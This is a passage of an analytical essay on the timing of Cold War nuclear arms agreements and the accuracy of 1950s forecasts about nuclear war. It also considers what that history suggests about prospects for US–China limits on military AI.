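Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, recounts that Moscow rejected President Johnson's overtures for substantive arms talks until late in his term, while it rapidly expanded its force of intercontinental missiles. It became interested in negotiating as it approached parity with the United States. Nixon wrote to his adviser Henry Kissinger that the Soviets had "closed the gap" and wanted to talk. He wanted to keep them from pulling ahead. The two sides did not settle on strict equality, since the Soviet Union kept more launchers and the United States expected to keep its lead in warheads. A forecaster who had watched missile numbers would have expected no agreement in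 1964 but some agreement around 1970.

A forecaster who expected no agreement before parity would have missed the test ban, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while the United States was far ahead. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told the Senate that the treaty could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at the underground testing that remained legal. So parity seems to matter for agreements that cap arsenals, and much less for partial measures that leave the leader's advantage intact.

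A related explanation is that agreement had to wait for mutual vulnerability, when each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. According to Cameron, Kennedy had realised by the time of the test ban that an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. If mutual vulnerability had been enough to produce limits on arsenals, they should have come years before 1972.

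### Inspection and satellites

For most of the period, the United States asked for more inspection, which the Soviet Union called spying. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that both positions were reasonable. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is not cheating, but it may also reveal where the state's forces are weak and how to attack them.

Their model has two states, one that can arm in secret and one that watches it. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watcher can use part of the saving as a reward for good behaviour, to be withdrawn if it detects cheating. If we leave out the discount that the model applies to future gains, a deal without inspectors can hold when

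[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the new weapon, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the deal, G is how much better off the cheat is with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

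For illustration, suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If a period of cheating has a 5 per cent chance of success, the deal holds as long as the watcher detects at least 16 per cent of failed efforts. If the chance of success is 15 per cent, the watcher must detect 76 per cent. At 20 per cent, the deal fails even if the watcher detects every failed effort. Monitoring therefore has to be better when a state can get the weapon faster.

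Inspectors raise τ, but they add a second condition. The watcher must not learn so much that attacking or racing ahead becomes more attractive than keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran both weapons concealment and his personal security. The United States was then trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

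As early as 1951, the CIA warned in a report that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War arms control agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

The dispute over inspections explains why the 1963 test ban left out underground tests, but not why governments took so long to settle for banning the rest. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018) recalls that American aircraft detected the first Soviet test in 1949, so a ban on atmospheric tests could probably have been monitored from a distance well before 1963.

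Coe and Vaynman compare the failed freeze of 1964 with SALT I and attribute the different outcomes to satellites. The freeze would have limited the missiles themselves and called for inspectors on each side's territory, while SALT I limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count. This explains why the 1972 agreement capped launchers but not warheads. It explains the date less well, because American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since August 1960, before the freeze failed, although they later improved. The freeze would also have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, so comparing these two cases cannot separate the effect of better monitoring from the effect of parity.

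Governments also had to build the means of verification. American engineers had imagined reconnaissance satellites by 1946, but The National Interest describes years of failure, including television pictures too blurred to use, before the CIA succeeded with film that parachuted back to earth. The government then had to create agencies to run the satellites and interpret the pictures.

Negotiators can also redesign inspections to reveal less. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, which were small enough to move on trucks, the United States first demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. The 1987 treaty used a narrower scheme. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

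### Germany and Berlin

Another group of historians thinks that arms control had to wait until political disputes were settled. Berlin lay inside East Germany but was divided among the powers that had won the Second World War, and in 1958 and 1961 Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers leave. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work Cameron summarises, reads these ultimatums as a warning about West Germany. No treaty had confirmed the division of Germany, and Moscow feared that a nuclear-armed West Germany would try to undo it.

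Kennedy considered a trade in 1961 in which West Germany would renounce nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would guarantee Western rights in Berlin, but he was unwilling to force it on the West Germans. In Trachtenberg's account, the test ban achieved much the same thing indirectly. A country that signed could not test in the atmosphere, which made it far harder to develop a first bomb. The understanding was that the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone, West Germany would stay non-nuclear, and the United States would keep a large force there more or less permanently. These terms were not in the treaty's text, but the treaty rested on them as part of what Trachtenberg calls "a whole web of understandings that lay just below the surface".

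This is the only explanation so far that accounts for why the test ban came in 1963, since it ties the ban to the end of a long confrontation over Berlin. But the test ban was part of that settlement, so it is hard to say that the settlement came first and caused it. A forecaster in 1962 would have had to predict the settlement itself.

The explanation also fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China tested a bomb in October 1964, and continued Chinese tests and signs that India might follow worried both superpowers. In the second half of 1966 they compromised. The United States quietly let a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet lapse. The Soviet Union accepted a West German seat on a committee that discussed NATO's nuclear plans, and stopped insisting on wording that would have banned NATO's existing arrangements for sharing American weapons. These concessions removed the main obstacles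 to the treaty.

The timing of limits on arsenals is harder to explain by political settlements. Agreements on Germany's borders and Berlin, reached in 1970 and 1971, preceded SALT I. But Berlin had been fairly calm since 1963, and if that calm had been enough, the superpowers might have limited their missiles in the mid-1960s. The settlements probably made the 1972 agreements easier to reach without determining when they came.

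### Did the Cuban missile crisis produce the agreements of 1963?

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after almost two weeks in which war seemed possible, Khrushchev agreed to remove them. The hotline agreement followed eight months later, and the test ban within ten months.

Many accounts say the Cuban missile crisis led to nuclear arms control. The crisis "provided the first impetus to pursue true nuclear arms control", according to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history from AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats. Nye writes that both leaders drew lessons about cooperation from coming close to war, and that Kennedy's speech of June 1963 laid the basis for the test-ban talks. Cameron emphasizes the Soviet side, arguing that failure in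 Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that he had nothing more to gain from confrontation.

Nearly everything in the test ban existed before the Cuban missile crisis. Talks and a testing moratorium had already taken place, and Britain and the United States had proposed a ban that exempted underground tests in August 1962, two months before the discovery of the missiles. It is therefore wrong to call the crisis the "first impetus" for the test ban.

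Bidgood (2025), in *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today’s Nuclear World*, finds that arms control followed some of the Cold War nuclear crises she studied but not others. When it did, she attributes it mainly to a leader's existing belief that arms control prevents nuclear war. Kennedy had strongly supported arms control long before the Cuban missile crisis, which gave him an opportunity to act. Bidgood adds that a president who put more faith in a stronger deterrent might respond to a crisis with an arms build-up.

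The Berlin crisis of 1961 supports her argument. It involved the same two leaders. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall that August, and within three weeks the Soviet Union had abandoned the nuclear testing moratorium.

Kennedy's beliefs cannot explain why Khrushchev accepted in July 1963 the test ban he had refused the year before. The most likely explanation for the Soviet change is the Cuban missile crisis, though Moscow's quarrel with China, which was coming into the open that same summer, may also have contributed. The crisis probably brought the test ban forward, perhaps by years, by removing Soviet resistance to a draft that already existed. The case that it hastened the hotline is stronger, because the hotline dealt directly with the difficulty of communicating in a crisis. The crisis explains very little about the 1972 SALT agreements, since the superpowers spent most of the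 following decade adding missiles.

Forecasters should therefore not assume that a frightening incident will lead to a treaty. A crisis raises the chance of one for a year or two, and raises it much more if negotiators already have a draft and the leaders on both sides want an agreement.

### Experts, leaders and domestic politics

Before the two sides could agree, someone also had to work out what an agreement between enemies could achieve. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits this to an American "epistemic community", a network of specialists with recognised expertise and shared beliefs about how the world works. Physicists, economists and strategists, including Thomas Schelling, developed the idea that two hostile powers could make each other safer through arms control. They also concluded that missile defences could be dangerous, because a country that felt protected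 might be tempted to strike first. Leaders' expectations rested heavily on such theories because there had been no nuclear war to learn from. The American government adopted the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiation. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and became law in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Adler's explanation fits the 1972 ABM Treaty well. Persuading two governments that they should leave their cities undefended takes time, and much of the theory behind that idea dates from around 1960. The explanation fits the test ban less well, because a test ban needed no such theory, although scientists did much of the work on detecting tests.

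Experts seem to have designed the agreements, but it is less clear that their theory moved the people who signed them, whose motives seem to have been political. Cameron argues that the search for stability cannot by itself explain the negotiations, and he shows that Nixon privately shared many of the doubts of SALT's critics. Nixon then defended the agreements at home in the language of the arms controllers. This could work because, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018), the 1972 treaty served disarmament, stability and American advantage at once, so people with different aims could support it.

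These politics were largely about Vietnam. Opposition to the war had turned into opposition to new weapons, and in August 1969 the Senate preserved Nixon's missile defence system by a single vote. Nixon could not count on Congress to fund a response to the Soviet build-up. By late 1970 he had little to show on Vietnam or China, and Cameron writes that the White House sped up the arms talks because it needed a breakthrough on at least one issue. The two sides agreed on a framework in May 1971, and Nixon signed the agreements a year later, in time for his re-election campaign.

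Miller, in *Politics over Promise*, sees domestic politics as the main impediment to arms control. But domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also enable agreements between adversaries, according to the New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*. That fits the United States in 1972 better than in 1963, when Kennedy was in his third year in office.

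Coe and Vaynman object that domestic politics is secondary. They argue that hawks block agreements because the inspections that would reassure them are too dangerous for the other side to accept. This is persuasive for underground testing, where the two sides argued for years over inspections, but less persuasive for 1971, when Nixon, in political trouble, gave new urgency to talks that had stalled over which weapons to limit.

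Explanations based on leaders do well in hindsight, but they would not have predicted either date unless the forecaster knew who would be in office and what that person would need. Anyone forecasting more than a few years ahead has to average over possible leaders.

### Which causes could recur with military AI

Parity could come sooner in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the United States and China to reach major advances in AI at nearly the same time. They point to Chinese models such as DeepSeek, which compete with Western ones despite export controls. But parity in AI may be harder to recognise, because governments can hide military uses behind public commercial models, and two evenly matched rivals may each believe that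 the other is ahead.

Inspection will probably take longer, and for some limits it may never be workable. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), which asks how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation, places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The prospects are worst when the two uses look alike and the technology runs through much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would then have to see algorithms, training data and patterns of deployment, which satellites cannot count and which are commercial and military secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, τ is low, and λ may be high if a state can quickly turn a civilian system to military use.

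But a dead zone need not be permanent. Coe and Vaynman show that governments gave up on limiting air forces between the world wars partly because civil and military aircraft were too similar. Vaynman and Volpe now list aircraft among the technologies whose civil and military versions are clearly distinct. They propose that leading states and companies create the same distinction for AI, for instance by running military systems on separate hardware or giving them verifiable markings. An agreement about visible things, such as a type of armed drone, could come much sooner than one about what the software can do.

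The timing of a political settlement does not depend on how fast the technology develops. The nearest equivalent of Berlin is Taiwan, and nobody can say whether that dispute will be settled, frozen or fought over. A formal settlement may not be necessary, since a tacit understanding was enough in 1963. A shared worry about third parties might also help bring about an agreement, as it did in 1966. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that the main danger from advanced AI is that it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. If Washington and Beijing came to agree with him, they might restrict other people's access to AI well before they restricted their own armed forces.

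Learning about AI could go faster than learning about nuclear weapons did, because AI is in use. Nye makes this point about cyber attacks, which are frequent enough for defenders to learn what works, whereas nuclear strategists had only hypothetical wars to learn from. He also warns that continuing technical change upsets early strategies, so some of the lessons will go out of date.

AI experts also start with an advantage, because the theory of arms control already exists, but they disagree about what the problem is. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster and more open development could make the world more stable by shortening a period of dangerous uncertainty, while Miles Brundage argues that the speed is itself the danger. The arms controllers of the 1960s also had factions, but they agreed on enough to give a government a single recommendation.

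Leaders who want an agreement could take office in either country at any time, or not for decades. A crisis is just as hard to predict. Leaders might also learn less from it than they did from the Cuban missile crisis, because the two sides could disagree about whether software, a commander or an enemy had caused it.

### A clock or a set of conditions

A forecaster can use this history in two ways. One is to estimate a typical lag from past delays and expect agreement after about that many years, without considering what caused them. The other is to identify the conditions that make agreement likely and expect it when they hold, regardless of the year.

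No single explanation gets both dates right, so a forecaster who is unsure what caused the delay may do better to assume a constant rate of agreement than to rely on a wrong theory. But a constant rate ignores news. It would have given the same chance of a treaty before and after Kennedy's and Khrushchev's announcements in June and July 1963.

Suppose the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year while the conditions are unmet and 15 per cent once they hold. The chance of agreement within ten years is then about 10 per cent if the conditions stay unmet and 78 per cent if they already hold. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance that they already hold, and expects no change, should put the chance of agreement at 30 per cent (0.3 × 78 + 0.7 × 10). That is not far from the best-fitting nuclear clock's 44 per cent. The two forecasts differ more clearly when evidence about the conditions arrives,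 because the forecast based on conditions can then move most of the way towards 10 or 78 per cent.

Conditions are also easier to misuse. One mistake is to list five, give each a 50 per cent chance and multiply, which yields 3 per cent. This assumes that all five are necessary and independent. But the 1963 agreement did not require parity, and the conditions affect one another, since a leader who wants an agreement will also fund better monitoring and try to calm the political disputes. The opposite mistake is to call a condition met because an agreement looks close. Writing down in advance what would count as meeting each condition helps to avoid this.

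| Condition | What showed it in the nuclear case | What might show it for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rough parity | Soviet missile numbers approaching American ones in the late 1960s | Both governments say privately and publicly that neither can win a decisive lead |
| Monitoring | Satellite photographs from which analysts could count silos | A joint trial in which inspectors identify a restricted system without seeing its software |
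| Political settlement | Agreements on Germany's borders and Berlin in 1970 and 1971 | A lasting understanding over Taiwan, even an unwritten one |
| Shared expert view | American ideas about missile defence taken up in Moscow | Specialists from both countries recommend the same limit to their governments |
| Willing leaders | Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric tests in June 1963 | A leader gives up a military use of AI first and invites the other to follow |

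A partial measure should require fewer conditions than limits on central weapons. The test ban needed willing leaders, less tension over Berlin and a way to detect violations from outside a country's borders. SALT I also needed nuclear parity and satellites good enough to count launchers.

Even when all the conditions for an agreement are in place, it is not nearly certain. In early 1960 the nuclear testing moratorium was holding, experts had proposed a system for detecting tests, and a summit was due in Paris in May. Two weeks before the summit opened, the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. The summit collapsed, and the test ban treaty took three more years.

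## Were the pessimists of the 1950s wrong?

By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had failed for fourteen years to agree on a general plan to control nuclear weapons, and many well-informed people expected worse. The test ban in 1963 and the absence of nuclear war might seem to show that these pessimists misjudged the situation, and that today's pessimists about military AI may be doing the same.

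"Pessimism" covers at least three claims: that no worthwhile agreement with Moscow was possible without political change, that nuclear war was near unless governments brought the weapons under control, and that the problem had only partial and temporary remedies. A person could hold one of these and reject the others. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who became the best-known prophet of nuclear war, also campaigned for a ban on the hydrogen bomb, which would have been pointless if he had thought agreement impossible.

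To score a forecast, we need to know what the forecaster predicted, by what date, and under what conditions. Most forecasts made in the 1950s lack at least one of these.

### Doubts about any agreement with Moscow

In April 1950, less than a year after the first Soviet atomic test, a group of American officials led by Paul Nitze gave President Harry Truman a secret strategy paper, *NSC 68*. They agreed with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report that effective control of atomic energy required international ownership of atomic plants. They argued that inspectors would also need access to every part of the Soviet Union, which the Soviet system could not tolerate. They saw no hope of negotiating effective control before "a genuine and drastic change in Soviet policies", and they doubted that such a change was possible without a change in the system itself. For some time, they wrote, any American offer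 of a general settlement could be "only a tactic".

The officials did not rule out all agreements. They expected to negotiate on specific issues if Moscow became more accommodating, and advised signing only agreements that were enforceable or that the Soviet Union could not violate undetected. In the text reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, they concluded that a rapid Western build-up might eventually bring the Kremlin "to negotiate acceptable agreements on issues of major importance".

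*NSC 68* was right as a forecast about comprehensive control, since no international authority has ever owned the world's uranium mines and reactors. It can also be read more broadly, as predicting that Moscow would sign no important agreement until Soviet policy had changed drastically. That prediction was wrong only if the treaties were important and Soviet policy had not changed drastically by the time Moscow signed them.

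The signs of change that the officials mentioned in 1950 are a fairer test of whether the change occurred than the arms control treaties, because treating each treaty as proof would be circular. The officials wanted the Soviet Union to open itself to inspectors, sign peace treaties with Germany, Austria and Japan, and give up its influence over Eastern Europe. By 1972 it had signed only the Austrian treaty, and in 1968 it had invaded Czechoslovakia.

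If the test ban and SALT count as substantive, the broad forecast failed in 1963 and again in 1972. Critics say they don't, because neither superpower gave up a weapon it really wanted. If they are right, the forecast held until the 1987 treaty that abolished both sides' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy about as drastically as anyone in 1950 could have asked.

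The officials were only partly right about how agreement would come. They expected Western strength to wear down Soviet resistance, and Khrushchev did accept the test ban while he was far behind in missiles and had just retreated over Cuba. But SALT doesn't fit their theory, because Moscow became interested in limiting missiles as it caught up.

Nitze's group also worked for one of the two governments that would have had to agree, and a forecast of deadlock is partly self-fulfilling when a negotiating party makes it. The group wrote that even if the Soviet Union accepted effective control of atomic and conventional arms but kept its other policies, the United States might not be able to agree.

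Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, had similar doubts about disarmament but distinguished it from more limited agreements. *Morgenthau Connects Disarmament With Solution of Political Conflicts*, an unsigned newspaper report, describes a talk he gave at Harvard during a break in the Geneva test-ban negotiations. He thought that unsolved political conflicts made meaningful disarmament impossible, and that disarmament conferences had become "a kind of ritual". He said that anyone who wanted effective inspection wanted either a utopia or no disarmament at all. But he saw the test talks as a sign that both sides could reach "limited technical agreement". He also thought that the two countries might reach a balance in which neither could destroy the other's forces in an attack.

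Morgenthau gave no dates, but he described the next decade well. The 1963 test ban was a limited technical agreement that avoided inspection, and the superpowers did not disarm.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a physicist, made the boldest forecast with a deadline. In December 1960 he told an audience of American scientists that if the arms race continued and spread to more countries, some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years at most. As an alternative, he proposed that governments restrict nuclear arms, starting with an agreement to stop tests. No nuclear weapon exploded outside a test in those ten years, so the forecast was wrong if read as unconditional.

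Whether Snow was wrong also depends on the test ban. If a ban that permitted underground tests was the kind of restriction he meant, governments took his alternative and his forecast no longer applies. If the ban was too weak to count, they did not take it, and he was wrong. Dismissing the treaty makes *NSC 68* look better and Snow look worse, and no single view of the treaty makes both of them wrong.

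In one of his bolder forecasts, Russell wrote in 1950 that the century would end with humanity extinct, civilisation in ruins or the world under one government, unless something unforeseeable happened. UnHerd asked in 2021 what the unforeseeable thing had been, but there may not have been one. Nye recounts that Bernard Brodie and other strategists concluded in 1946 that the only rational military policy was to deter war. Decades of deterrence were therefore a foreseeable fourth possibility, so Russell's exception for unforeseeable events does not make his forecast right.

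Later, in February 1958, he gave humanity an even chance of surviving another forty years, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958). The next year he denied having said that extinction by the end of the century was the most likely outcome. In a letter quoted in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 131490* (2017), he wrote that he had said only that "the chances of extinction or survival were even".

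By 1961 Russell was more alarmed. Curnow (2002), in *Bertrand Russell, 'Has Man a Future?'*, reviews the book Russell published that year and finds him clearly convinced that catastrophic nuclear war was highly likely within ten years unless something radical prevented it. Curnow concludes that Russell was wrong, since nothing radical happened and the war did not come.

That is fair to the 1961 forecast but not to the 1958 odds. If the risk is constant, an even chance over forty years is 1.7 per cent a year, or only 16 per cent over ten years. The 1958 odds were about extinction and the 1961 forecast was about war, but Russell saw little difference between the two. In *The Last Essay* (1967), he called it practically certain that the next serious war would exterminate humanity.

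### Why peace does not refute a probability

Suppose that in 1955 a forecaster gave nuclear war by 1980 a 30 per cent chance. No such war came, but that does not make the forecaster wrong, because the forecast treated peace as more likely than war.

Peace is still evidence about how far to trust each of the three forecasters. Suppose we trusted them equally at first. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply our starting trust in each by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

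| Chance given to war | Chance given to peace | Our trust before | Our trust after peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 33% | 54% |
| 30% | 70% | 33% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 33% | 6% |

Peace greatly lowers our trust in the forecaster who was nearly sure of war. It slightly raises our trust in the one who put the chance at 30 per cent, because that forecast did much better than the worst of the three. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of certainty, such as Snow's.

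A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Because war didn't happen, the forecasts of 5, 30 and 90 per cent score 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.81, so 5 per cent wins. But if the true chance of war was 30 per cent, there was still a 70 per cent chance that the forecaster who wrongly said 5 per cent would get a better score than the one who correctly said 30. Telling the two apart takes many cases, and the Cold War is only one. Ten independent rivalries would all stay peaceful 60 per cent of the time if each had a 5 per cent chance of war, but only 3 per cent of the time if each had a 30 per cent chance.

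### RAND's numbers

Most people who worried about nuclear war in these years gave no odds. An exception came from RAND, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. Its *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This keeps a persuasive or senior colleague from swaying the rest. Eighty-two people took part in six panels, one of which dealt with preventing war.

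In January 1964 the median member of the war panel gave a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years and 25 per cent within twenty-five. Both figures imply a risk of about 1.1 per cent a year, so the panel expected the danger to stay about the same. The members thought a war would most probably grow out of a political crisis (45 per cent) or a smaller war already under way (37 per cent). They gave inadvertence 11 per cent and a surprise attack in calm times 7 per cent.

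The panel had answered the same question in June 1963, before the test ban. None of those who replied both times raised their ten-year estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth. Gordon and Helmer suspected that events in the seven months between the two replies had made the experts more hopeful. If the test ban was one of those events, the experts thought it lowered the danger only somewhat.

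The panel had given a 75 per cent chance of twenty-five years without a third world war, which is what happened. At that rate, the chance of forty years of peace is 63 per cent, while Russell had put the chance of survival over forty years at 50 per cent. Forty years without catastrophe therefore favours the panel's estimate only slightly. Someone who began undecided between the two should now give the panel's about a 56 per cent chance of being the better one.

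Expertise did not guarantee accuracy either. In the same study, RAND forecast that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon and humans would have flown past Mars and Venus.

### Near misses and hindsight

A peaceful outcome is weak evidence of how likely war was, so some people look instead at how close the world came to it. In January 1961, weeks after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which produced a nuclear explosion. This was the sort of accident Snow feared, though the safeguards worked that time.

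During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who took part in the same deliberations, later thought the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as high as one in a hundred. Kennedy's estimate implies that two weeks in 1962 carried more risk than RAND's panel gave to the following twenty-five years, while Bundy's implies that they carried about as much as the panel gave to an average year. Near misses make it hard to call the pessimists foolish, but how much they support the pessimists depends on how dangerous each incident was, which is as uncertain as the original forecasts.

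Knowing the outcome also makes it look more inevitable than it was. We remember that Khrushchev turned his ships around, so it is hard to take seriously the possibility that he might not have. If Russell had been right about extinction, nobody would have been left to record it, so every extinction forecast we can check has failed, whatever the true odds were.

### Warnings that change what happens

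Many of these forecasts were also attempts to prevent what they described. Russell's 1954 BBC broadcast on the danger of hydrogen bombs reached more than six million listeners, and McMaster University's *Man's Peril* quotes him as saying he wanted to make the world understand the dangers. A successful warning makes its own forecast wrong, and Gordon and Helmer listed such self-defeating prophecies among the objections to their own method.

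This cannot excuse every failed warning. A fair test is to ask what the forecaster said would avert the disaster, and whether it happened. Russell called for a ban on the hydrogen bomb and some form of international government. He got neither, and there was still no war, which counts against him. The chemist Linus Pauling asked for less. In January 1958 he submitted a petition to the United Nations signed by 9,235 scientists, which is reprinted in Russell's *Has Man a Future?* (1961). It called for an agreement to stop tests and argued that control was feasible while only three powers had the bomb. Those three signed the test ban five and a half years later, though by then France had the bomb too. The scientists' campaign probably helped bring about the ban, but it is hard to say how much.

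The link between warnings and policy is clearer for the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. At the end of the 1970s there were about seven, counting India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which had not declared its weapons. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed.

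His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, was more specific. According to Cameron, McNamara thought that West Germany and as many as seven other countries could soon acquire nuclear weapons: China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. Four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built weapons or tested a device, though not all of them soon.

After China's first test in 1964, a government committee under Roswell Gilpatric warned that American influence would shrink if other countries followed. It added that it was unrealistic to hope Germany would abstain if poorer countries acquired the bomb. Cameron places this warning among the pressures that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kennedy's range may therefore have been reasonable for a world without that treaty. None of the four countries that went nuclear belonged to the treaty when it did so,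 and the four that abstained all joined. But the count alone cannot show whether the treaty held those four back or mostly attracted countries that had already decided against the bomb.

### No cure, only small decisions

The mathematician John von Neumann, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, set out the third kind of pessimism in *Can we survive technology?*, an article in *Fortune* magazine (von Neumann, 1955). He argued that technology had outgrown the size of the earth and its political units. He expected the resulting crisis to develop far beyond all earlier ones by 1980, but thought it would be presumptuous to give a firm answer on whether it would lead to war by then.

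Von Neumann dismissed the idea of banning dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques were too close together to separate, and that military secrecy, which depends on a similar separation, succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, but an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if governments had already settled the disputes that made the authority necessary. The remaining option, he wrote, was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

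This was the most accurate of the three kinds of pessimism. It was also the safest, because it set no deadline and gave no odds. But governments were still proposing draft treaties on general and complete disarmament seven years later, and he would have been proved wrong if one had taken effect. Instead the superpowers made separate agreements on Antarctica, emergency communications, atmospheric tests, orbit, the seabed and missile launchers.

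The word "correct" makes his prescription more demanding than it sounds. If the chance of a fatal mistake is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for twenty-five years is 78 per cent, which is close to the RAND panel's estimate.

von Neumann was too gloomy about how long a narrow restriction could last. He thought that any separation of harmful from useful technology would probably dissolve within a decade, yet the atmospheric test ban has been in force for more than sixty years. In his defence, the test ban restricts where a government may explode a bomb, not what its scientists may study. He also expected control of the global climate to make the nuclear problem look simple, which has not happened. He had warned readers that most first guesses about the political effects of new technology are wrong.

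Cameron cites the view of Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, that the partial agreements of 1963 to 1972 made nuclear war less likely in a way that preserved "the existing distribution of power". On this view, the small decisions were correct mainly from the standpoint of Washington and Moscow, and states without the bomb had less reason to call the result a success.

### The optimists by the same rule

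Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959, argued in *The Arms Race* (1958) that general disarmament was politically feasible. As a forecast, this has failed so far, and anyone who faults Russell because the war he warned of has not happened should fault Noel-Baker too. Noel-Baker could reply that governments never seriously tried to disarm, much as Russell could reply that catastrophe had been possible all along. Claims that something could happen are hard to refute, whether they are hopeful or frightening.

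Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, did better on this question. Grossman (1958) reports in *Disarmament Discussed* that Kissinger said he lacked the faith, and perhaps the imagination, to hope for total disarmament. Fourteen years later he helped Nixon conclude SALT. But being right on this question did not make him reliable on another. In 1979, as Nye recounts, Kissinger predicted that American nuclear weakness would make Soviet risk-taking "exponentially increase", and the opposite happened.

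The more modest optimists wanted arms control without disarmament. *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, included the psychologist Erich Fromm's case for unilateral disarmament and Thomas Schelling's essay on reciprocal measures to stabilise the arms race. Schelling hoped agreements would leave neither side able to gain by striking first. The 1972 agreements succeeded by that standard, since they left both countries open to retaliation.

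Cameron recounts that by 1985 Schelling thought arms control had "gone off the tracks". Negotiators had argued over the number of weapons while leaving accuracy, speed of delivery and warheads per target largely unrestrained. Cameron argues that this was because American leaders kept improving their forces, partly to reassure allies who might otherwise have wanted their own bombs. Schelling was right that rivals could agree on stabilising limits, but he also expected stability to remain the purpose of the talks, and it did not.

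RAND's experts were optimistic about what policy could achieve. When they assumed that governments would vigorously pursue the measures each expert favoured, the panel's median estimate of the chance of war within ten years fell by three quarters, from 10 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. The typical member lowered their own estimate by only about a quarter. Governments did not do what the experts had assumed, so this forecast cannot be scored.

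### Verdicts and what they mean for AI pessimists

| Forecast | If the test ban and SALT count as substantive | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing important without drastic Soviet change (broad reading of *NSC 68*) | Wrong in 1963 and 1972 | Held until 1987 |
| Bombs going off by 1970 without restrictions (Snow) | Lapsed, because restrictions began | Wrong |
| Catastrophic war highly likely within ten years without radical change (Russell, 1961) | Poor, because neither treaty was radical | Poor |
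| No general cure, only partial measures (von Neumann) | Right | Right about the cure, too hopeful about the measures |
| Limits that make a first strike less attractive (Schelling) | Right in 1972, less so afterwards | Wrong |

It seems more reasonable to count the treaties as important, since both ruled out things that the superpowers might otherwise have done. If so, the pessimists about Moscow were right that comprehensive control would not come before the Soviet Union changed, but wrong that nothing important could. Those who expected only partial measures were right. Those who called war nearly certain within ten years were wrong, but the absence of war does not refute the more moderate odds that Russell and RAND's panel gave.

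The same three claims now appear in arguments about military AI. The nuclear record supports the claim that no international authority will take charge of the technology. It gives much less support to the claim that the United States and China will sign nothing binding while they remain rivals, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding limit less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The peaceful end of the Cold War is weak evidence for or against the claim that military AI will lead to catastrophe without controls.

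Pessimists today would be more useful than those of the 1950s if they gave their forecasts a date and a probability and said in advance which agreement would change them. Snow named an agreement on tests but did not say whether a partial ban would be enough. Anyone who now predicts an AI disaster within ten years unless governments restrict autonomous weapons should say whether a ban on those that target people would be enough or whether the restrictions must cover all autonomous weapons.

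## How long other weapons took to come under agreement

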